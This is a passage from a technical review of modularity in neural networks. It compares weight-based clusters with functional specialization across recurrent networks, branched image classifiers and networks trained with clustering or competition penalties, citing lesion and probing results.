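Lange and colleagues compared functional clusterings with one another and did not cluster a weight graph, so their study does not directly test structural clusters. It does show that "the function" of a neuron is ambiguous, since it can mean what drives the neuron or what the neuron affects. A group of neurons can share a function in one sense but not the other.

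The rewired toy network illustrates the difficulty for structural clusters. Its eight edges form a ring, which is best cut into two equal halves. There are four ways to do this, each with an n-cut of 0.5. Two of them group H1 with H2, which has the same input, and the other two group H1 with H3, which has the same output, so the graph provides no basis for choosing between shared input and shared output.

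Rescaling the hidden neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, can break the tie. If we double the weights into each hidden neuron and halve the weights out of it, the grouping by shared input has an n-cut of 0.2 and the grouping by shared output has an n-cut of 0.8. The opposite rescaling swaps the two values. So in this network, the scale of the weights determines whether spectral clustering finds neurons that respond to the same things or neurons that have the same effects.

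Real weight graphs are less symmetrical, but clusters found from them could still reflect mostly inputs in some layers and mostly outputs in others. Such clusters could pass one of Hod and colleagues' tests and fail another. The visualization score and the test of whether neurons respond to the left or right digit are upstream tests, while the class range is a downstream test. In VGG-16, clusters from the weights did well on the visualization score and badly on the class range. Their neurons may have shared inputs but not outputs, though problems with the class range itself could also explain the result.

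A researcher could easily test this on the networks that Lange and colleagues trained. The test would be to cluster the weights, apply the resulting groups to each of the eight similarity tables, and calculate Q. A high Q for the upstream tables and a low Q for the downstream ones would show that the weights reveal shared inputs and little else.

### Modules in recurrent networks

Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Boundaries in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a version of this comparison on a different kind of network, one with 100 recurrent neurons. Recurrent neurons send signals back to one another, so the network's state carries information from one moment to the next. In one task, the network received two noisy streams of numbers and had to report which had the higher average. In the other, it received a "go" or a "no-go" signal and had to report after a delay which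 one it had received.

Tanner and colleagues grouped neurons by the correlations between their activities, again maximizing Q. A network trained on the two streams had four modules. Activity in one module rose as the evidence favoured stream 1, with a correlation of 0.78, and activity in another rose as the evidence favoured stream 2. The other two modules responded to the signal that marked the start and end of a trial. In 100 more networks, the average correlations for the two evidence modules were 0.73 and −0.74.

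The researchers then cut the connections from one module to the output neurons. Cutting the stream 1 module's connections reduced accuracy almost to zero on trials where stream 1 was the right answer and didn't change it on the others. Cutting the stream 2 module's connections did the reverse. In the go/no-go network, cutting off one module reduced accuracy on "go" trials but not on "no-go" trials.

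The result for the two streams is a double dissociation, but these are easy to get in a task with two possible answers. A network that can no longer answer "stream 1" will always answer "stream 2", so it will be wrong on every trial where the correct answer is "stream 1" and right on all the others. The lesion shows that the output neurons use the module's signal, but not that the module weighs the evidence, because other neurons could do that and pass the result to the module.

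In a further experiment that comes closer to showing this, Tanner and colleagues cut connections between the recurrent neurons within a module, starting with the strongest, and then fed a large constant input into one of the streams. They measured how far the input moved the network's state from the boundary between the two decisions. On average over 100 networks, damage to one module weakened the effect of stream 1 but had a limited effect on stream 2, and damage to the other module did the opposite. Since the same lesion affected the two streams differently, the size of the damage alone can't explain the result.

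In this experiment, the researchers defined the modules by the signs or relative sizes of each neuron's weights from the two input streams. The modules are therefore very simple structural clusters, based on two weights per neuron. Lesions showed that they had partly separate functions. Tanner and colleagues describe the modules in their networks as "nearly decomposable", meaning that damaging one has mostly separate effects from damaging another.

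The choice of similarity measure also matters. Clustering with Lange and colleagues' covariance, which ignores signs, would probably have merged the two evidence modules, because their activity is opposite. The merged module would track the difference between the streams, which is a reasonable description of its function, but lesioning the whole module could not reveal the dissociation.

### Does shared activity mean shared effects?

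Tanner and colleagues also lesioned each recurrent neuron separately. They started the network from many different states and measured how much each lesion changed the network's state one step later. Neurons with correlated activity tended to have similar patterns of lesion effects. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.59 for the go/no-go task and 0.26 for the two streams.

Much of this link between what neurons respond to and what they affect could come from the way the lesion works, so the result may not contradict Lange and colleagues as much as it seems to. Removing a neuron takes away its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so the lesion does more damage in states where the neuron is more active. Two neurons that are active in the same states will have similar patterns of damage even if they send their signals to different places. The measure records the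 size of the change to the network's state but not its direction, which would show whether two neurons have the same effect. It would count H1 and H2 in the rewired toy network as identical.

The similarity of neurons' recurrent weights was a poor guide to the correlations in their activity, but the similarity of their input weights was a better one. Tanner and colleagues clustered neurons by their input weights and applied those clusters to the activity correlations. The resulting modularity (Q) was 0.33, well above the values for 1,000 random reassignments of the neurons. Liu, Khona and colleagues likewise report in *Growing Brains* that recurrent networks trained on tasks with several components can form functional clusters that don't match strong recurrent connections.

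Tanner and colleagues found that the network's *Jacobian* was a better guide to which neurons had similar activity than the recurrent weights were. The Jacobian is a table of how a small change in each neuron would affect every neuron a moment later, and they averaged it over the states that the network passed through during a task. The similarity of two neurons' rows in this table correlated with the similarity of their activity, on average at 0.40 for the two streams and 0.27 for the go/no-go task. However, the Jacobian depends on the network's current state as well as its weights, so calculating it means running the network. For recurrent networks, this removes much of the appeal of finding modules from the weights alone.

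Modules based on activity also change with the inputs. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, Tanner and colleagues calculated modules separately for each set of images. Two sets showing the same digit gave more similar modules than sets showing different digits. In a recurrent network trained on two tasks, one could tell from the modules which task the network was performing. A structural cluster always contains the same neurons, so it can't match all of these groupings equally well. An experiment that finds a poor match on one set of inputs might find a better one on another.

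### From digits to language models

MNIST is a weak test of whether different parts of a network handle different sub-tasks, because recognizing a digit may not have separate sub-tasks. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and think that upstream and downstream clusters could match better in larger networks with more structured tasks. In their networks, the number of clusters was mostly between two and six and changed little with training, so it may depend more on the images than on what the networks learned.

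Nobody seems to have repeated their full comparison on a large language model. Tanner and colleagues did find activity modules in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using nine sentences about cars, houses and cats. Modules in the first layer reflected both the subject and the form of a sentence, while those in the next two layers mainly reflected the subject. This doesn't settle whether the two kinds of cluster match, because the test used so few sentences and didn't measure what the modules affect.

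*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found another form of this distinction in language models. It identifies sets of dimensions in a model's internal state whose signs, positive or negative, show that a concept is present. Flipping those signs made words associated with the concept less likely, so these dimensions affect the output as well as indicating the concept. But forcing the signs towards the values that indicate the concept had no effect, and the researchers needed a separate set of dimensions to make a model express it.

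*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Some features strongly affected a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a grammatical concept from the model's internal state) but did not have a comparable effect on the text the model wrote. The paper describes this observation as anecdotal and suggests that representing a concept may be different from using it to generate text.

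*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a more specific downstream measure. It starts with words that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and calculates how a small change in an internal activation would alter their total probability. It can also add up this effect over the words the model goes on to generate. Output sensitivity, by contrast, gives every output equal weight and covers a single answer. A measure for one concept could show that two neurons both promote refusal even if all their other effects differ.

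*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a classifier to judge whether a cluster is better explained by the model's inputs or by its predictions. The classifier receives examples of the words and contexts in which the cluster occurs, along with the words the model predicts next, and labels the cluster "input", "output", "both" or "unclear". The predicted words come from the model's final layer, so they are only indirect evidence about what a cluster in an earlier layer does. Lesioning the cluster and checking whether those predictions change would be more direct evidence.

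## Networks with separation built into the wiring

When a structural cluster fails a test for distinct function, the clustering method may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Béna and Goodman avoid this uncertainty by fixing the boundary before training. They build small recurrent networks from two modules, limit the number of connections between the modules, and measure whether each module takes on its own sub-task. Controlling the number of connections also lets them measure how separate the modules must be to specialize.

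### A task that needs one bit in each direction

The network receives two images of handwritten digits, and in the main experiment each module receives only one of them. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network should output the first digit. Otherwise it should output the second.

Suppose the digits are 0 and 3. Module A receives the image of the 0 and module B the image of the 3, and neither image alone determines which digit to report. If A signals "even" and B signals "odd", both modules have enough information to determine that the answer is the second digit. B should then produce a strong output for 3, and A only weak outputs. The network takes its answer from the module with the largest single output, so it answers 3. The modules run for two to five time steps, usually with the same images at each step, which gives them time to exchange these signals.

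Each module therefore needs to recognize one digit and receive one bit about the other, compared with about 3.3 bits for the other digit's full identity. The experiment tests whether training produces this obvious division of labour.

Under this rule, the second digit is a correct answer on 60 percent of trials and the first on only 50 percent, because two identical digits always have the same parity and either one is then correct. To remove this imbalance, Béna and Goodman trained the networks to give the answer under the opposite rule as well. (Their formula and their worked example state the rule in opposite ways, but this makes no difference, since the networks learn both versions.)

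### How separate the modules are

Every neuron in a module connects to every neuron in the same module, including itself, so a module of $n$ neurons has $n^2$ internal connections. Another $n^2$ connections could run from A to B, and $n^2$ from B to A. Only a fraction $p$ of these exist. The network then has $2n^2(1+p)$ connections, of which $2n^2$ lie inside the modules, a share of $1/(1+p)$. Each module has half of all the connection ends, so random wiring would put a quarter of the connections inside each module, or half in total. The modularity score is the difference between the two shares:

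$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

In the main experiment each module has 25 neurons, so 625 connections are possible in each direction:

| Fraction p | Connections each way | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

At a Q of 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.5, each neuron still receives an average of 2.5 connections from the other module, even though the task requires only one bit to cross. Reducing the 62 connections to one raises Q by only 0.09 but greatly reduces how much the modules can communicate.

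This Q also counts connections but ignores their weights. If training made each connection between the modules ten times as strong as the average connection inside them, a Q calculated from the weights would be 0 at $p=0.1$. Training can therefore remove much of the separation that the designer imposed.

### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman measure specialization in three ways. Each measure gives a score for how strongly a module is linked to a digit, and they rescale it so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If $M(m,k)$ is the rescaled score for module $m$ and digit $k$, the specialization of the network is

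$$F=\frac{1}{2}\left|\,[M(A,1)-M(A,2)]-[M(B,1)-M(B,2)]\,\right|$$

$F$ is 1 if each module is linked only to its own digit, and 0 if both modules are linked equally to both digits or both specialize in the same digit. A high value therefore requires the modules to specialize in different digits.

*Probing* tests what information a module contains. The researchers freeze the trained network and train a separate classifier to identify one of the digits from one module's output. Suppose the classifier for module A identifies the first digit 95 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.33. If module B has the same scores with the digits swapped, $F$ is 0.61.

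*Ablation* tests what the network loses without a module. The researchers freeze the network, train a new readout to identify both digits from the two modules together, and then mask one module completely. If masking A ruins recognition of the first digit but spares the second, and masking B does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation. The general objections to lesions still apply, but this test measures performance on each sub-task directly. Hod and colleagues could not do this because they did not know what the sub-tasks were.

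*Correlation* tests what a module responds to. The researchers compare a module's activity on pairs of trials that share one digit. If its activity is more similar on pairs that share the first digit than on pairs in general, the module is linked to the first digit.

### Weak specialization until almost nothing crosses

Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4. All three measures of specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. They followed similar curves, which is some evidence that they measure the same property. Most of the later experiments use probing alone.

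The same Q can allow very different amounts of communication between modules in networks of different sizes. At a Q of 0.49, modules of 100 neurons each would have about 100 connections in each direction, compared with about 6 for the 25-neuron modules in this experiment.

The sharp rise near the maximum is also less impressive because each module sees only its own digit and can learn about the other only through the connections between the modules. With only one such connection coming in, a module will almost inevitably specialize. The sparsest networks also did the task poorly. Their accuracy was about 60 percent, which under the rule above a network could reach by always reporting the second digit. Specialization was therefore strongest in networks whose modules had largely failed to exchange the one bit that the task requires.

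Weak specialization is also open to interpretation. A low $F$ shows that information about both digits has spread across both modules, but it doesn't show that both modules help recognize both digits. Probing detects any trace of the other digit, even if the network doesn't use it, and a module that receives 62 signals from the other module may contain such traces without helping to recognize that digit. The new readout in the ablation test can also use information that the original network didn't use.

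Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that well-separated modules must have separate functions. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of networks with built-in modules, also notes that a modular design does not guarantee that the modules will specialize.

### What else makes modules specialize

Béna and Goodman varied several other conditions and found that some mattered as much as the separation. The modules specialized less when the two digits often matched, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialized more when each module received letters from its own part of the alphabet instead of digits from a common set.

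Part of the effect of matching digits could come from the measure. Suppose the digits match on 55 percent of trials, and each module encodes only its own digit, and does so perfectly. A classifier trained to predict the other digit from a module could give the module's own digit and be right 55 percent of the time. If the researchers tested the classifiers on pairs that match this often, $F$ would be 0.5 instead of 1, although each module processed only its own digit.

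Modules also specialized more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them. When the modules received separate inputs, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. It appeared when a module was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that, in networks without built-in modules, training that favored fewer connections led to functional modularity.

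Sharing inputs between the modules does not change Q, because Q depends only on the connections within and between them. Two networks can therefore have the same Q but specialize to very different degrees. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* addresses this with additional indices for how groups of neurons relate to the network's inputs and outputs.

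The design of the output affected how much the modules specialized. In the main experiment, each module had its own output, and the network used the more confident one. One module often came to make most of the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that one module deciding while the other supplies context is arguably a form of specialization, which their measures do not detect. When both modules fed a common output instead, they specialized more under all conditions and did not need such extreme scarcity. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialization. Because the main experiment's output design discouraged the kind of specialization it measured, the level of Q at which specialization appeared should not be treated as a general threshold.

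Even complete separation can make little difference to what a network learns. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, compared a recurrent network of 50 neurons with two unconnected modules of 25 neurons each. The networks learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. In the modular network, each task had its own module, though both modules fed a common output. When the weights started large, the two designs performed similarly and had similar patterns of activity. When the weights started small, which forces a network to develop more compact representations, the modular network used overlapping patterns for similar tasks and separate patterns for dissimilar ones, but the single network did not. The modules were unconnected in both cases, so the wiring alone could not predict whether the separation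 would matter.

### Specialization that changes from step to step

These measures treat specialization as a fixed property of a trained network. Béna and Goodman also measured it at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a common output. When the images didn't change and the modules had many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level, probably because all the information was available from the start and further communication added little.

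When the researchers added changing noise to the images, each step brought new information about the digits. With this noise, specialization in highly connected modules continued to fall over time, especially when the noise was strong.

In another version, both inputs began as pure noise and each digit appeared at a random moment. Neither module specialized before a digit appeared. When the first digit appeared, both modules began to specialize in it, even the one that didn't receive it directly, which had nothing else to process. When the second digit appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and specialization later declined as the modules shared information. More connections made these changes faster.

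The weights stayed fixed throughout each trial, so a structural cluster would have kept the same neurons, but its apparent function would depend on when the researcher measured it. Tanner and colleagues found that modules based on activity change with the input. Here, a module's function also changes, even though its membership is fixed. The problem is most serious for recurrent networks, where information can pass back and forth between modules.

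### Branches that take on consistent roles

The evidence from image classifiers is more encouraging. Some image classifiers contain branches, which are parallel series of layers that do not exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that related features often collect in the same branch.

The earliest example is AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Its designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it efficiently on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch learned to detect black-and-white stripes and edges at particular angles, and the other learned to detect broad areas of colour. Voss and colleagues report that the same division appears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other networks whose first layers are split, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

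Later layers can show the same pattern. InceptionV1, another image classifier, has nine blocks of four branches each. In one block, all nine channels that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the block's 256 channels. The probability of this would be about one in 400 million if features were distributed at random. In the next block, all 30 channels that detect curves and related shapes are in a branch with 96 of 480 channels, which would have a probability of less than one in $10^{20}$ by chance.

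Kernel size could also explain the specialization in InceptionV1. The specialized branches use five-by-five kernels, which are larger than their neighbours', and large kernels may suit certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two blocks are adjacent and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size explained everything, the same features should be concentrated in the five-by-five branches of both blocks, but one branch has colour detectors and the other has curve detectors. Specialization was much less clear in AlexNet's later layers, where it consisted of dozens of small groups that were hard to distinguish from noise.

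Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop produces the pattern. If the first layer of a branch happens to contain slightly more colour detectors, features that use colour form most easily in the next layer. Training then favours more colour detectors in the first layer, because the next layer's features use them.

They describe what the channels detect but do not lesion the branches. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a workshop submission from 2021, reports lesion tests on small networks with two branches. The networks looked at images of striped patches and estimated two of their properties at once. The table gives the average error in estimating the angle of the stripes:

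| Network and training | Intact | Better branch alone | Other branch alone | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, angle and colour | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, angle and size | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| The same, switching tasks every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| The same, switching every ten epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

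(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

In the first network, one branch was convolutional and the other was fully connected. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch handled the angle and the other branch handled the average colour. Identical branches usually specialized too, though less completely.

The last two rows show that the training schedule can change how the branches divide the tasks, even when the architecture stays the same. When training switched between the tasks every ten epochs, both branches contributed to both tasks. The intact network also made larger errors, so some of this sharing may reflect incomplete learning or forgetting. A separate branch does not necessarily have a function either, since one branch went unused when the network with different branches was trained on only one task.

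### Why the branches specialized more

These results conflict less with those of Béna and Goodman than they seem to. Branches have no connections between them until they rejoin, which corresponds to $p=0$, where modules specialize most. The branched networks therefore can't show how much specialization would remain if a tenth of the possible connections between branches existed.

The sub-tasks also differ. Recognizing a digit takes the same skills on the left as on the right, so there is no reason for the two modules to learn different kinds of features. Colour and orientation do require different features. Béna and Goodman also found more specialization when the two modules' inputs came from different sets.

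A branch's size could also affect how much it specializes. In the experiments where both modules received both digits, the modules specialized when they were too small to do everything. The branches in an InceptionV1 block also all receive the same input, and a branch with 32 of a layer's 256 channels can't hold every feature in the layer. Voss and colleagues note that specialization is clearest when a branch is a small part of its layer.

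The two studies also use different standards for specialization. Voss and colleagues consider a branch specialized if features of one type collect there. The probing test measures whether another module contains any usable information about the same thing. Even if one branch has every curve detector, a classifier might still identify curves from the edge detectors in another branch, so a branch that is clearly specialized by the first standard could get a low score by the second. Running the probing test on the branches of InceptionV1 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

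### From built-in modules to clusters in a dense network

The modules of Béna and Goodman are far more separate than the clusters that Filan and colleagues found in ordinary networks. At $p=0.1$, only 9 percent of a module's connections lead out of it, compared with 50 percent if the wiring ignored the modules. In the pruned digit networks, about 70 percent of a cluster's connection strength led out of it, compared with about 77 percent if the wiring ignored the clusters. If modules can fail to specialize strongly when only 9 percent of their connections lead out, the small difference between 70 and 77 percent is weak evidence that clusters have separate functions.

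But clusters that form during training might reveal more about function than boundaries a designer imposes. A designer removes connections without knowing which ones the network will need, and training has to work around the gaps. A dense network starts with every connection available, so weak links between two groups may mean that signals from one were of little use to the other.

Voss and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They applied singular value decomposition to the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1 network, which have no branches, to find the main differences in how neurons connect to the next layer. Like spectral clustering, this places neurons with similar connections close together. The main difference was between neurons that detect colour and neurons that detect black-and-white patterns, as in AlexNet's branches. The second seemed to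 be between fine and coarse patterns, which suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its features by fineness. They trained a network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches did differ in both colour and fineness.

In this case, the groups of neurons found from a dense network's weights had recognizably different features, and they predicted how neurons would be organized in a branched network. The evidence covers only the first layers of image classifiers, where features are simple and easy to recognize. It also concerns only what the neurons respond to, not what they affect.

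Groups with separate functions may also have strong connections between them. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) compares isolated modules with a fully connected network trained for the same separation. The fully connected network developed functional modules, though isolating the modules worked better. Strong inhibitory weights kept its modules separate by cancelling unwanted activity. In a graph built from the absolute values of weights, like that of Filan and colleagues, these inhibitory weights would be strong edges, so spectral clustering could merge two groups because they suppress each other. Keeping the signs of the weights would help to detect such cases.

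Béna and Goodman measured specialization only in the two modules they had defined, and they acknowledge that this could miss specialized groups spread across both. For example, if half the neurons in each module tracked the first digit and the other half tracked the second, $F$ would be close to 0 even though the network contained two perfectly specialized groups.

A researcher could use these networks to test structural clustering directly. They could hide the module boundaries, cluster the neurons by their trained weights, and calculate $F$ for the resulting clusters rather than the original modules. Repeating this at different values of $p$ would show whether clustering finds specialization that the imposed boundaries miss, and when it recovers the two modules even though they share their work.

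## Networks trained to have clustered weights

Béna and Goodman removed connections between modules before training. A gentler method leaves every connection in place but penalizes those between groups, so that training keeps only the most useful of them. Filan and colleagues tried this with multilayer perceptrons, which became more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Later studies have separated the groups much more strongly and then tested whether they do different things.

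### A penalty on weights between groups

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, trained a network for one epoch and then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons on both sides of one weight matrix into four groups. They trained for ten more epochs with an extra term in the loss that rewarded weights inside the groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define the *clusterability* of a matrix as

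$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\delta(g_i,g_j)}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $\delta(g_i,g_j)$ picks out pairs in the same group, as in the formula for Q. The network then minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Random weights in $k$ equal groups have a clusterability of about $1/k$, and the maximum is 1.

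The 2024 formula uses the raw weights instead of their squares, so positive and negative weights can cancel. Two weights of 0.5 inside a group and two weights of 5 and −5 between groups would get a perfect score of 1, although almost all the connection strength is between groups. Squaring the weights prevents this, but small weights then have almost no effect on the score. The first layer of the toy network has a clusterability of 0.99, even though 10 percent of its connection strength is between the families.

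In the 2025 paper, fine-tuning raised the clusterability of Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups. If the weights within groups were all one size and the weights between groups were all another, a score of 0.97 would still leave about a quarter of the total strength between groups.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also stopped searching for clusters and used equal blocks of neighbouring neurons instead. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave a slightly better score at first, but the advantage disappeared during training. The penalty therefore trains the network to fit groups chosen in advance and doesn't reveal groups it would have formed by itself.

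### Smaller circuits, but no extra specialization

The main test used a small network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers of 64 neurons. After clustering, its clusterability was 0.99 and its accuracy was above 95 percent on every class. That accuracy was probably measured on training images, since the much larger VGG network in the lesion tests reached only 83 to 87 percent.

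The researchers lesioned the groups in two ways. They switched off one group and left the other three on to test whether the network needs that group to recognize a class. They switched off the other three to test whether the group is sufficient by itself. One group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another was sufficient for recognizing ships. The 2024 paper presented such results as evidence that the penalty produced specialized clusters.

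The 2025 paper withdrew that conclusion. An early version was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, but the revised version reports that groups in an ordinary network also specialized by class. Those groups were arbitrary blocks of neurons, so damage can be concentrated in particular classes without any separation in the wiring. The comparison serves the same purpose as Hod and colleagues' random control groups, and without it the truck and ship results looked much more impressive than they were.

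Results for language models were no better. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma model on chemistry questions and found hardly any specialization by type of question, with or without the penalty. The clustered version also performed worse. Their GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text describes the bars in one chart as counts of the groups that can solve an example alone, while an appendix describes them as counts of the groups that can't.

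A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) solved the task completely with every part fully clustered. Its internal representation of the numbers was very similar to that of ordinary networks, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm despite drastically different wiring.

One benefit of clustering that remained after the revision was smaller circuits for individual classes. Golechha and colleagues found these circuits by pruning each CIFAR-10 network until only the connections needed for one class remained. The circuits had on average 61 percent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, ranging from 33 percent more for aeroplanes to 90 percent more for dogs. For MNIST digits, the average difference was about 38 percent.

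The penalty may have produced part of this difference directly, by shrinking weights that pruning then removes. The researchers think this is unlikely because they count only 1,024 connections between groups in a network of 271,424 parameters. But a matrix that links two layers of 64 neurons in four equal groups has 1,024 weights inside the groups and 3,072 between them. The total number of parameters is also the wrong comparison, because the circuits contain roughly 1 percent of the network or less, at most about 2,700 parameters. Losing even 1,024 candidate weights could therefore make them noticeably smaller. Smaller circuits are easier to study either way, but they are weak evidence that the network reorganized its computation.

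### Groups that compete for each input

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun argue that clustered weights reduce accuracy and don't give groups meaningful roles. Their alternative, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into groups and lets only the group with the strongest response process each image, without constraining the weights.

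The method measures a group's response by the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A softmax turns the responses into probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_k$, and the network adds a routing term to its loss:

$$L_{\text{route}}=\overline{H(q)}-H(\bar q)$$

Here $\overline{H(q)}$ is the average entropy of these probabilities for single images, and $H(\bar q)$ is the entropy of the average probabilities over a batch of images. Suppose there are four groups, and for each image one group has a probability of 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each. If each group is the most probable one for a quarter of the images, the routing term is 0.17 − 1.39 = −1.22. If the same group is the most probable one for every image, the term is 0.17 − 0.17 = 0. The term is also 0 if all four groups are equally probable for every image. Training therefore favours choosing one group clearly for each image,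 but different groups for different images. The routing term does not use the class labels.

In the simplest version, the groups are fixed blocks of neighbouring neurons. Most of the results use a softer version, in which each group's centre is fixed but its width can change during training. In both versions a neuron's position determines its group, so the groups are not structural clusters.

To measure specialization, Rossigneux and Haroun calculate the *mutual information* between an image's class and the group that responds most strongly to it. This is the amount by which knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the group. With four groups, it ranges from 0, when the class reveals nothing, to 1.39, when every class always uses one group and the groups are used equally. These are the results for groups in the second of three fully connected layers:

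| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 47.8% | 0.114 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 | 49.0% | 0.139 |
| Competing groups | 57.8% | 0.649 | 48.9% | 0.493 |

(ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs.)

These figures barely support the claim about accuracy. Clustered weights lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100, almost the same drop as competition caused, and did not lower it on CIFAR-100. On two other random subsets of ImageNet, clustered and ordinary networks had nearly the same average accuracy.

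The difference in information about class is much larger. Competing groups carried about 13 times as much as clustered ones on ImageNet-100, and 3.5 times as much on CIFAR-100. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

### Do the two accounts measure the same thing?

Golechha and colleagues test what the network can do with and without a group. Measuring the mutual information between an image's class and the group that responds most strongly can miss specialization completely. Suppose group A responds with 10 to every image, while group B responds with 5 to dogs and 0 to everything else. Group A always responds most strongly, so the mutual information is 0, even though group B detects dogs perfectly.

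The comparison also favours competing groups, because their training rewards having a clear winner for each image and different winners across images. The ordinary and clustered networks aren't trained to give special meaning to which group is strongest, and all their groups stay active. The routing term doesn't use the labels, so the link between winning group and class is a real finding. But images of one class tend to look alike, and a network trained to route images to groups will often send similar images to the same group.

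Lesions provide a fairer comparison. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each ImageNet-100 class to the group that most often responded most strongly to it. They then disabled each group and compared the fall in accuracy on its own classes with the fall on all the others:

| Network and layer | Fall on own classes | Fall on others | Difference | Classes in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 39 |
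| Clustered weights, second layer | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 69 |
| Competing groups, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 28 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 45 |
| Clustered weights, third layer | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 86 |
| Competing groups, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 28 |

In both layers, the difference on this test was roughly twice as large with clustered weights as in the ordinary network. This conflicts with the conclusions of Golechha and colleagues and of Rossigneux and Haroun. In the second layer, competing groups carried far more information about class than arbitrary groups in an ordinary network, but were hardly more specific.

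Rossigneux and Haroun emphasize that the competing groups share the classes evenly, while one clustered group in the third layer has 86 of the 100 classes. A group with that many classes is a poor example of specialization, but the advantage of competition in that layer depends on how the results are combined. If we calculate the difference for each group and weight it by the group's number of classes, the average is 18.3 for competing groups and 18.7 for clustered ones. The lesion results come from one training run per method, so they can't settle the disagreement.

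Some of the difference also comes from the way the test assigns classes to groups. As in Tanner and colleagues' experiments, a lesion does more damage to classes for which the neurons are more active, so it will usually harm the group's own classes more. This would explain why even the ordinary network has a positive difference in every group.

Both accounts also use class, or type of question, as a proxy for function, so, like the class range, they could miss a group that handled only the left digit in the digit-sum task.

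### Penalizing long connections

Another kind of penalty depends on the distance between neurons and doesn't specify the groups. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalized long connections, which may also be at a disadvantage in brains because they need more wiring. They found modular structure in networks trained on many simple tasks. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks and reported modules that were distinct in both position and function.

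Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and controlled an agent in three simple environments. In the first, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a four-by-four grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal on a grid of the same size while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third had moving obstacles in a three-by-three-by-two grid. The networks received the positions of objects relative to the agent as input.

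The penalty is

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum\log\big((d_{ij}-0.95)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

where the sum covers all the weights and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons that weight $w_{ij}$ connects. Neighbouring layers are one unit apart, so distances run from 1 for a straight connection to 1.41 for the longest diagonal. A weight of 1 costs about eight times as much on the longest diagonal as on a straight connection. The logarithm also makes one large weight cheaper than several small ones with the same total, which encourages the network to use few connections.

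During training, the program regularly swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens their strong connections. Swapping changes the neuron positions used to calculate the penalty, but not what the network computes. Inputs and outputs move too, and the coordinates for each direction ended up near the actions for moving in that direction.

### Finding the modules and disabling them

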